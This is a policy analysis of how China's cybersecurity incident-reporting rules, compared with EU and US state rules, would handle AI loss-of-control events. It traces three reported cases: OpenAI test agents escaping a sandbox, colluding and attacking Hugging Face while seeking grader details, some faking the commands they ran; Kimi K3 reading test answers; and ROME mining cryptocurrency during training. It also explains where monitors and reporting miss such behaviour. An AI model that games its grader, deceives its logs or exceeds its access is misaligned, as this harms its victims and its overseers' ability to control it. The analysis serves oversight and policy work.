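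Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law does not fill the gap. *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide that Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, commissioned from a Beijing law firm, treats the article as a statement of principle.

Developers can still call the hotline about an event below the threshold, because the measures don't forbid it. A company that was alarmed enough might well do so.

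### When the clock starts

Law firms disagree about when the four hours begin. Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) counts them from when the incident occurs. PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) counts from when the company becomes aware of it, and Zhong Lun from when the company detects it. Latham & Watkins says the measures don't specify the starting point, but infers from earlier CAC guidance that the period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident.

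When a website goes down, the company usually finds out within minutes, so it matters little whether the reporting clock starts at the incident or when the company learns of it. But when a model has been cheating for a month, Clifford Chance's reading, which counts from the incident, would put the company in breach long before it knew anything was wrong. Counting from awareness is fairer, and most of the firms expect it, but it gives companies a reason not to check their agents' logs, since a company that checks daily will start the clock often and one that never checks may never start it. This is less of a problem for ordinary outages, because customer complaints soon alert the company.

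Even an attentive company may need days to work out what happened. When monitoring software flags a strange action, engineers have to decide whether the model disobeyed, misunderstood its task or followed a badly written instruction. OpenAI had access to its own logs, but it took until 20 July 2026 to find that its agents had probably carried out an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that ended on 13 July, according to its technical report.

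News of an incident then has to reach whoever files the reports. PwC advises companies to escalate incidents internally within 30 to 60 minutes and to have trained contacts available day and night. This is sensible for a data breach, which a security team would recognise at once. But a researcher who sees a model behaving oddly during training may think of it as an interesting result for a paper rather than an incident.

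The measures' two-stage report could help here. If the deadline in a rule for AI ran from when a company had reasonable grounds for suspicion, the company could send a few lines on the first day and correct them later.

### The case for reporting to the state

Under China's system, the authorities can learn of a major incident at any company in the country within hours, when an agent may have reached only a few outside machines. Companies that share information voluntarily might take weeks to agree on what to say.

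The duty also has legal force. Under the measures, a company that conceals a serious incident breaks the law, and the manager responsible may too. Companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join a voluntary scheme, which depends on companies' willingness to embarrass themselves in front of competitors.

A single authority can also see patterns that no company can. Suppose agents at three companies in three provinces misuse the same plug-in in the same week. Each company might think it had a minor bug. With reports from all three provinces, the CAC could recognise a common cause, and CNCERT could warn everyone who used the plug-in. But each incident might be too small to require a report.

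Reporting confidentially to a government office also carries less risk than publishing. A detailed account of how an agent got out of its sandbox would help other developers, but it would also help anyone who wanted to build an agent that could escape.

### Why companies may keep near misses to themselves

The CAC receives incident reports and also oversees the registration and security assessment that public AI services need before launch. A developer that disclosed a near miss would be telling the regulator that could hold up its next model. It might reasonably expect questions, an inspection and a delay, while a rival that didn't report a similar near miss would release its model on time.

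The CAC's interest in political content makes this worse. A company might be willing to show officials how its agent escaped but worry about what else they would find in the logs, such as users' questions.

The evidence for this effect is limited because near misses that companies hide leave no public record. The effect may not be very strong in China, since large developers deal with the CAC regularly and have a lot to lose if it discovers that they misled it. Some have already helped CNCERT study dangerous plug-ins, though it is much easier to be open about other companies' products than about one's own.

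Other developers also have no assured access to what the authorities learn. The measures provide for officials to inform other government departments, but give companies no right to see a report or a summary of one. If one developer reported that an agent had escaped from a widely used type of sandbox, its competitors would find out only if officials decided to tell them. CNCERT routinely publishes warnings about software flaws, so it might publish one about the escape. But a useful warning about a model's behaviour would need to describe the model's training and instructions, and companies regard much of this as secret.

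### Europe, California and New York

Western rules allow much more time to report AI incidents than China's do, but some specifically cover loss of control. The table compares the events closest to loss of control.

| Rule | Event closest to loss of control | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2025 measures | None named; the event must count as a cybersecurity incident | 1 to 4 hours | Usually the provincial cyberspace office |
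| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out | 5 days | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases can go to another suitable authority |
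| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | A new state office |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. But Zhang and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable models have binding duties under the AI Act, and must show compliance in other ways if they do not sign the code. The code's shortest reporting deadline, two days, is for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Its deadlines run from when a developer learns that its model was involved, which avoids the dispute over when China's four-hour deadline starts. Companies can also report without admitting wrongdoing, a protection that the Chinese measures do not offer.

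SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering a model that misbehaves in private. Most of the incidents it defines require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun to do harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

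Excluding tests designed to make models lie is sensible, because researchers run them often and would otherwise have to file frequent reports. The law still covers some testing, so if a model deceived its developer during an ordinary test of its programming skills, the developer might have to report it.

California also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This gives officials some information about unreleased models even when nothing has gone wrong, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

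New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to Zhang and colleagues. Legislators amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the two states should require reports of much the same events.

The rules would apply differently to the agent that switched off the software recording its actions. China would not require the company to report it. The EU code probably wouldn't either, unless the model had also exfiltrated its parameters or caused serious harm. California would require a report if the agent had deceived its developer and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company would make that judgment itself, and could usually find a reason to call the increase immaterial if it wanted to avoid reporting.

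California would then have the more useful report, but it might arrive two weeks after the discovery. That would be far too late if the agent had also copied itself elsewhere. China's four-hour deadline would be much better, but it would not apply. Regulators could combine China's deadlines with something like California's definition.

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models there, so a Chinese developer whose model copied its own parameters outside the company's systems might have to report this to the EU, whether or not China required a report.

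### Reporting in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI risks and finds that only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Sixteen had such arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks, so governments seem better at looking for AI risks themselves than at getting others to report them.

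The researchers broke readiness down into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for AI incidents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on each indicator. The top two grades count as "relatively stable". They used public documents up to 31 August 2026 and looked for records of official action since January 2024.

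The figure of six probably overstates how many countries handle near misses well. To reach the second-highest grade, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and at least one published case that the authorities received or handled. For the highest grade, it must also share information between institutions and either cover near misses or have officially responded to an incident in a public database. A country could therefore get the highest grade without requiring anyone to report near misses, even though the indicator's name includes "near-miss sharing".

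The criteria disadvantage countries that keep reports confidential. A government that received a hundred AI incident reports but published nothing about them could not reach the top two grades. This could affect China, whose system sends reports up to officials but does not require them to publish anything.

China is one of the 24 countries, but the researchers did not give countries overall scores or rank them, and they mostly compared groups of countries by income. They counted only rules and channels for AI and explicitly excluded general cybersecurity rules. The 2025 measures and the 12387 hotline would therefore not count in China's favor on their own, though the duty to report unlawful AI content might, since it is specific to AI. A low grade for China would show that it lacks dedicated AI reporting, but not whether its cybersecurity reporting would work for an AI incident.

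The study has other limits. The researchers caution that an arrangement may exist even where they found no evidence of it, and that their findings do not extend beyond the sampled countries, more than half of which are rich. They counted EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one set of rules could raise three countries' grades. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included staff from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, though one of the two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at Cambridge.

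The recommendations would fix some faults in China's own system. They include common fields for incident reports, sharing of near misses, and clear boundaries between confidential and public information. The researchers also want discoveries by individual companies to lead promptly to better protection elsewhere, which the 2025 measures leave to officials' discretion.

### Reporting between governments

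An AI agent that escaped in Hangzhou could attack computers in Ohio within minutes, so governments also need to warn each other. Only seven of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises. Those seven may not have promised to notify anyone, because a country could qualify by joining a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and issuing joint guidance with a foreign agency.

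On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange was due by November.

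For such a channel to work, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident. The World Internet Conference study suggests specialist contact points in each country, criteria for escalating an incident and deadlines for responding. China already has domestic contact points and deadlines. Its escalation criteria come from the severity grades, so if Beijing also used them for the channel, an AI model's blocked attempt to escape from a Chinese laboratory would not qualify.

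Each government can also pass on only what it knows. If a Chinese developer has no duty to tell the CAC about a near miss, Beijing may have nothing to tell Washington. The United States has a similar problem because it has no comprehensive federal AI law. Developers' legally required reports go to state officials in California and, from 2027, New York, so Washington would need to get them from those states or from the companies before it could warn Beijing.

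## Recent incidents traced through the Chinese system

Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 have been reported in enough detail to trace through these rules. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In August, a security firm reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, had escaped a test sandbox. Some months earlier, a team linked to Alibaba had described an agent called ROME that started mining cryptocurrency during training.

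### What OpenAI knew before and after the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from doing such work, and it ran the agents in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out, collected passwords and access keys that other people had left exposed online, and used them against Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

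Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation had found the same account on that service and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, describing the event as a "security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026).

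There had been earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a server meant for software packages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The package server failed late on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

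Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The alerts were accurate. Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff knew that a test was misusing the package server but misjudged how serious that was.

### What only the internal records showed

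Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its servers but had to guess why. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on the company's post-mortem, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The usual explanation at that stage was that the agents were looking for the answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets.

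OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found from the agents' reasoning traces that they were mainly trying to learn how the program that marked the test worked. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answer without doing the task, but they believed the marking program would check their method and disqualify them. They attacked another company for information about this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

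The internal records also showed that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway because they expected the results to help the group.

Even these records were not fully reliable. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that an agent had appeared to run one command while running another. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two claims are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means that its system accurately recorded whatever output came back, genuine or fake. The fakes METR noticed were small trials aimed at the marking program rather than at human investigators. Still, an official who obtained a company's agent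 logs could not assume that every line was true.

METR's review has limits as a check on OpenAI. The three researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which were close to ones METR had already published and one of which OpenAI asked to add. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact unpublished details, although METR reports that no unmarked redaction mattered to its conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the review concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own response was out of scope, so the account of the 27 June decision, which matters most for early warning, comes from OpenAI alone.

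OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. It estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans quite openly in their reasoning.

### A thought experiment: the same events at a Chinese developer

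Suppose a developer in Hangzhou had the same models and alerts as OpenAI on the same dates, and its staff made the same decisions. Suppose also that Hugging Face is still an American company and that the developer follows the 2025 reporting measures honestly. This thought experiment ignores China's blocking of foreign websites, which might have hindered the agents or made their traffic stand out. The grades are judgments.

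| Date in 2026 | What the developer knew | What CNCERT could see | Likely grade | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet | Ordinary web connections | None | No |
| 27 June | An alert traced to the test | Nothing | None | No |
| 5 July | Someone had taken over an internal server, which then failed | Nothing | General at most | No |
| 8–10 July | Nothing new | Ordinary web connections | None that the developer could give | No |
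| 11–13 July | Nothing new | Perhaps some unusual outgoing traffic | Relatively large or major, if anyone had known the cause | Disputed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion | The news | None that the developer could give | No |
| 19 July | Agents had broken into its research systems again | Nothing, or little | General or relatively large | Possibly |
| 20 July | Its agents were probably behind the intrusion | The developer's report | Relatively large or major | Within four hours |

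On 5 July the developer had a harmed information system, which meets half of the definition of an incident. The other half is an effect on society, which would be hard to show because only the developer's own test programs depended on the server. Staff who were about to restart the tests would probably have seen no reason to call the CAC's hotline voluntarily.

CNCERT would have had little chance of detecting the attack while it was under way. The machines under attack were abroad, and the agents relayed much of their traffic through ordinary web services. Hugging Face or an American agency might have written to CNCERT, but only if they already suspected a Chinese source.

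The grade of the 19 July incident would depend on cost. OpenAI began rebuilding a computing cluster, a database and its storage after that day's events, and the cost could pass the 5 million yuan threshold for a relatively large incident. OpenAI's tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and its staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. If the four-hour reporting limit ran from the alert, the Hangzhou developer would have had to report about an hour and a half before anyone started to contain the problem. Officials could then have asked why the tests were still running, but the company would more likely have spent those hours working out what was happening.

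By 20 July the duty to report would be fairly clear. A lawyer could still argue against it because the victim was American and the definition of an incident refers to harm to the country, society and economy, presumably China's. But the developer's own systems had also been harmed, and an attack by a Chinese company's agents on a well-known American company would alarm Beijing. Officials would probably use the catch-all clause to grade the incident major. The provincial cyberspace office would receive a report within four hours and the CAC within another hour, a week after the attack had ended. If the rules are read as starting the clock when an incident occurs, the developer would already have been in breach since 11 July.

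The Chinese system would do better if the victim were also Chinese. A Chinese model-sharing site that found an intruder in its production machines would have four hours to report the intrusion if it counted as a relatively large incident, and officials would expect leads on the likely attacker. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server. If a Chinese victim had found a similar clue by 14 July, for example, the authorities could have called the developer that day instead of leaving the two companies to find each other by 20 July.

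The agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July ran on a different model from the first group's and used material that group had left behind. A call on 14 July might well have prevented the second break-in, though it would have come too late for the first victim. Compulsory reporting to one authority offers this advantage, but only if the victim notices the attack and has a duty to report it.

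The Hangzhou company would then have to send officials a final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model involved on 25 July. Counting from that date, the report would have been due on 24 August, two days before OpenAI published its own 37-page report. A Chinese developer could therefore have written something similar in time. But the measures would not have required it to publish the report, let in outside researchers or tell other developers how its agents had organised themselves.

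### Kimi K3 and the open sandbox

Frontier Security, an American firm, independently ran the test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its testing environment, using software that the UK AI Security Institute gives away, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). The institute did not run the test or make the finding, but press coverage makes the case easy to misattribute. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* describes an escape from an environment that a British government institute had developed, and The Straits Times later wrote that the model had bypassed that institute's sandbox. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete.

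Frontier was testing Kimi K3's skill at defending systems. Someone had left the sandbox's outgoing internet connection open by mistake. The model found that it could reach GitHub, then downloaded and read the answers to the test, as The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) recounts. It did not attack anyone.

The institute disputed Frontier's account. Its representative said the tool had no inherent vulnerability, Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims, and the problems came from how the firm had set up the tool. On the undisputed facts, "escape" overstates what happened, because Kimi K3 found a working connection, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through several barriers. The episode is better evidence that the model will cheat when it can than that it can defeat a well-built sandbox.

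Frontier considered the case more worrying than the American ones because those involved unreleased models or testers who had deliberately lowered the safeguards, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3. Yaron Singer, the firm's chief executive, called it "a very good hacking model" because it lacks guardrails. A test by the British institute and its American counterpart is better evidence for this than the sandbox episode. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. It completed a simulated attack of this kind in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network might be harder to attack.

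Frontier disclosed the incident in a public post, which Wired reported first. Moonshot did not immediately comment when Bloomberg asked. It is unclear whether Frontier warned Moonshot in advance or whether anyone notified the Chinese authorities. In a separate case in July, other models misused internet access that the testers had deliberately allowed. The UK AI Security Institute notified GitHub, whose platform the models had accessed, before publishing its account.

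It is also unclear whether Chinese authorities responded to the Kimi K3 report. The closest statement on record is Wang Lihong's September warning about models that had broken into outside systems, which Kimi K3 had not done. She referred to "several tech giants" and did not name Kimi K3. Global Times reported that at the same press conference she accused some countries of producing "misleading test reports" to discredit other countries' AI models, but she did not identify the reports. Her complaint suggests that Beijing may be sceptical of foreign tests of Chinese models, which is a problem when foreign testers are the ones who notice an incident.

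Almost nothing in this case would have triggered the Chinese system. The test ran on an American firm's computers, where CNCERT could not see it. It harmed no network, so there was no incident to grade. Moonshot did not have to report an event on another company's machines. The rule on risks in network products might apply if officials regarded the cheating as a security defect that threatened the public interest, but that would be hard to justify because the model used a connection its testers had left open.

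CNCERT could still have issued a warning, as it did for OpenClaw after outside researchers published flaws in it. Frontier advised blocking network access by default, allowing only the connections a test needs, and checking what the model did as well as its score. Chinese companies that run Kimi K3 as an agent could apply the first two measures immediately, and CNCERT could pass them on without grading anything or finding Moonshot at fault.

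### ROME and the firewall that noticed

The ROME incident is the best evidence for the view that network security can detect misbehaving AI. ROME is an agent that its developers built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models and later released. Its technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident in a passage about training data, among pages on speed and benchmark scores.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of rule violations from the team's training servers. Some machines were trying to reach parts of the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team met urgently and treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, suspecting a mistake in the network settings or an outside attacker.

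The violations recurred across several training runs, with no pattern in their timing. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent using tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started those actions itself. In one case it opened a channel to an outside address that could have weakened the team's control over the machine. It also diverted some of the team's chips to cryptocurrency mining. Nobody had asked for either action, and neither was necessary for its tasks. The developers interpret both as side effects of training the model by trial and error with rewards.

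This account comes only from the developers, who published no logs that would let others check it. It is still believable, partly because it embarrasses them. They do not say when the first alert came or how long the investigation took, and they do not mention telling any authority. The paper appeared in December 2025, a month after the reporting measures took effect, so the events may have happened before then.

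The firewall detected the misbehaviour by flagging traffic that broke the rules for those servers, though nobody had designed it to monitor AI. An agent trying to get computing power or outside access will often have to break such rules. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July also came from a cybersecurity tool. Both cases count against the view that the cyber authorities' methods are useless for misbehaving models.

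However, detection depends on where the sensor is. Alibaba Cloud's firewall protected machines that the developer rented or owned, and it had rules for which connections those machines were allowed to make. CNCERT would not have seen the agent probing the internal network. It might have recognised the mining from lists of known addresses, and could then have told Alibaba that a server seemed to be infected. For a small developer without a good firewall, such a warning could be the first sign of trouble.

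The message would also have pointed to the wrong cause. The ROME team had the firewall's alerts and its own logs, and still first suspected an ordinary fault or intruder. CNCERT, without any logs, would have had even more reason to suspect malware. A company that received its notice might clean the server, find no malware and close the case while the agent went on training.

Mistaking the agent for an outside intruder could even create a stronger duty to report than identifying it correctly. Chinese companies must report suspected crimes to the police, and an outsider breaking into a server to mine cryptocurrency would clearly qualify. Once the team learned that its own agent was responsible, it had no intruder to report. Under the cybersecurity measures, the stolen computing time would count as harm, but it probably cost far less than 5 million yuan and affected nobody outside the company.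 That makes it a general incident at most, which the company need not report.

### The three incidents side by side

The table's Hugging Face row shows the grade and duty that would apply to the hypothetical developer in Hangzhou. The other two rows apply the current rules to what happened, regardless of when the ROME incident occurred.

| Incident | First detector | Delay before the cause was known | Likely grade | Duty to report |
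|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The developer for the early signs; Hugging Face for the intrusion | 9 days from the start of the intrusion, 7 from its end | None or general for the early signs; relatively large or major for the intrusion | None for the early signs; 4 hours once the developer knew its agents were involved |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security, the outside tester | Not published, probably short | None | None |
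| ROME | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Not published; the violations recurred over several runs | General at most | None under the measures; perhaps to the police while the team suspected an intruder |

Delay is a poor measure of how well each party did, because some investigations were much harder than others. Frontier had one model and one test to examine. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it needed evidence from another company to connect its alert with the intrusion. The delay in the Hugging Face row also excludes the 27 June alert, whose source OpenAI's staff identified without outside help.

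These cases are public only because someone chose to write about them. The victim had already announced an intrusion and was investigating it when OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. Frontier reported on someone else's model. The ROME team described its incident alongside the training data it had created to make the agent safer, and it had a successful product to present. A Chinese developer whose agent did something similar, with no outside victim and no paper to publish, would have had no comparable reason to disclose it.

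## Ways to bring developers' knowledge into the warning system

Chinese developers can lawfully withhold information about most misbehaviour by their own models, so researchers and some companies have proposed ways to get this information to people who can act on it. Several proposals would have developers test for particular dangers and decide in advance how to respond to the results. Others would give a cloud provider, a government laboratory or an independent evaluator access to some of the developer's information.

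### Safety policies as a condition of registration

The most complete proposal, from Zhang and colleagues, would require a company to have a frontier safety policy before it could register a generative AI service. The policy lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for, the level of each that would cause concern (the capability threshold), and the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches that level. Anthropic worked with METR on the first such policy and published it in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the general structure in a 2024 paper, calls these promises "if-then commitments" and argues that they let people prepare for a danger without agreeing on whether it is close.

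When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold, so it switched on stronger protection against theft of the model and against users' attempts to bypass its safeguards. The model had harmed nobody and no system had failed, so officials would have had nothing to grade under China's severity guide.

Under the 2025 security standard, Chinese providers keep documents showing that their training data and data labelling followed the rules and that they have a sound plan for monitoring the model in use. The model must then pass tests for the standard's 31 risks before they offer it to the public. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy to the documents and catastrophic-risk tests to the assessment. At a minimum, the policy would name several thresholds above the current model's abilities and the safeguards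 for each. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or require particular safeguards at set levels.

The idea has a precedent in China. In a February 2024 draft of its security requirements, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. The 31 risks in the 2025 standard are mostly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

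Zhang and colleagues fit their scheme into the first two phases of Chinese emergency management. Writing thresholds and planning safeguards belong to prevention and preparedness. Testing models at set intervals belongs to monitoring and early warning, because the results show how close a model is to a threshold. The scheme also helps a little in the later phases. A company that has already decided what to do at a threshold doesn't have to decide during a crisis, and its test records would help investigators afterwards.

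The scheme would fill the grading gap for a model that tests show can help with biological weapons. Neither Chinese guide grades that result, but it would trigger safeguards under a safety policy, and the CAC could see it when the company applied to register. An agent's blocked escape attempt is harder to fit in because it shows a model's tendencies, while thresholds mostly describe capabilities. A test for self-replication might have warned the company beforehand, but the policy would need a separate rule for an actual attempt.

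Registration also comes after training and testing, when emergencies can already occur. ROME began mining cryptocurrency during training, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A safety policy covers models the company has not yet built, so registering one model could bind the company while it develops the next. Officials would still learn the new model's results only when the company applied to register it, unless the policy required earlier notice. Some American policies provide for such notice. Anthropic has promised to notify a US government body about models that need more than its second level of security, and Google DeepMind has said it will share information with the authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level. Chinese regulators could make such notices compulsory.

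Zhang and colleagues admit that safety policies work mainly against dangers that people can anticipate and measure. The policies depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their commitments. Zhang and colleagues' scheme also combines self-auditing with government oversight, so companies could under-report and officials could impose rigid requirements.

### Yellow lines and red lines

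China already has a template for such thresholds. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary example for developers, and version 2.0 followed in July 2026. The 2025 edition sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. If a model approaches the yellow line, the developer should add protection and oversight before going further. If it crosses the red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or public release. These lines are unrelated to the yellow and red warnings in the cyber system, which describe an expected incident.

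The framework sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One biological red line, as Zhang and colleagues quote it, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs the biological red lines with standard tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills that biologists use in research.

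A developer would have to turn that red line into something it could measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that biology graduates score 60 per cent on a set of questions and the developer puts its yellow line there. An early version of its model scores 45 per cent, so work continues. A later version scores 63 per cent, so the developer limits which staff can use the model, adds filters for biological requests and starts a more demanding test. It recruits volunteers without biological training, gives half of them the model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and compares how well the two groups plan a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. If the groups do about equally well, the model adds little to what people can already find, and it stays between the yellow and red lines. If the group with the model does much better, the model has made such work easier for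 untrained people, and the developer holds it back.

Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, known as a human uplift study, because it measures the extra risk from the model when people already have other tools. It is much more informative than the quiz score, since answering questions about a pathogen is far easier than making one. But someone must still decide how much improvement counts as "much better", and a company about to launch a model might decide differently from a health official.

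The framework also suggests predicting a model's abilities before it is trained, based on its planned size and training and the regular way performance improves with scale. If this worked, officials could have a warning before a dangerous model existed. But CAICT's view is that developers cannot reliably predict new abilities, which is a reason not to depend on this method.

The lines would give China a way to measure danger before losses occur, which its severity grades don't provide. They wouldn't improve reporting by themselves, because a developer can follow the framework without telling anyone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could require every new frontier model to undergo Shanghai AI Lab's tests and developers to report the results. The lab's methods are similar to those of American and British evaluators, so foreign governments might also be able to interpret its results.

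### CNCERT as a tester

On 18 May 2026 CNCERT announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). Digital Policy Alert classes it as a testing requirement for AI development that is still under deliberation. It is unclear what CNCERT would test and which companies would take part. "AI cybersecurity testing" could mean checking how well AI systems resist attack or how well they do security work, such as finding software flaws.

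Later national trials may be a clue to which one CNCERT meant. *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ*, a report by the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, describes trials in which 251 teams from 151 organisations looked for vulnerabilities, detected attacks, analysed security logs and identified suspicious activity by AI agents. The report does not connect the trials with CNCERT, so they may be a separate programme. If they are part of the initiative, CNCERT is mainly testing the use of AI for cyber defence.

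Such trials could still help with early warning. A model that is good at finding software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so its score would be a rough measure of a dangerous ability. Recognising a misbehaving agent in a log is also a skill that an AI emergency centre would need. The ROME team had to match firewall alerts with training records before it understood what its agent was doing. Security companies now sell software for this. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that QiAnXin's product for businesses links agents' sessions and tool use with their network behaviour. Similar software on the training servers might have detected ROME's mining sooner.

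To become a model evaluator, CNCERT would also need access to companies' unreleased models, tests for deception and evasion as well as hacking, and a rule about what happens after a bad result. Digital Policy Alert's summary mentions none of these.

Other Chinese bodies have more experience with testing models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. CAICT and more than 30 other organisations have also built a safety benchmark with over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. It mostly covers forbidden content, data security and social ethics, but CAICT added a category for frontier risks in 2025. CNCERT could leave the testing to CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab and concentrate on passing on the warnings. CAICT, which is under MIIT, would then have to send its results to CNCERT, which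 is under the CAC.

### What cloud providers could watch for

Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud providers look for rogue copies of models, an idea they took from a study of loss-of-control emergencies published by RAND, an American research organisation. These searches would help in two phases of China's emergency system, monitoring and response.

The idea is plausible because large models need a lot of expensive equipment. A server with eight 96-gigabyte chips has 768 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least two such servers just to load. An escaped model of that size could not run on a laptop, and the company renting out the servers would expect payment. A provider could look for a new account that received a terabyte file from an unknown address and then ran expensive chips continuously using a stolen payment card.

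This would probably have found nothing in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers and did not need to copy a model anywhere. ROME is more encouraging, since a cloud provider's firewall detected it. Open-weight models are the hardest case. Thousands of legitimate customers load Qwen onto rented servers, so loading it is not suspicious, and smaller versions run on machines that no provider can see.

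Cloud providers have no list of AI warning signs that they must report. Regulators could write one by building on the requirement, in place since 2009, that telecom operators report unusual traffic. But where the provider is also the developer, as with Alibaba, the company would be reporting on its own models, and regulators would have to rely on its honesty.

### Sharing what each party knows

To address the problem of scattered evidence more generally, the World Internet Conference study proposes that governments and companies divide responsibility according to who controls the model, its interfaces, its permissions and its uses, who has the information, and who can respond. If a bank's agent started making unauthorised transfers, for example, the developer would know about the model, the cloud provider about the machine, and the bank about the accounts the agent could reach. Each would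 carry out part of the response and share its evidence with the others.

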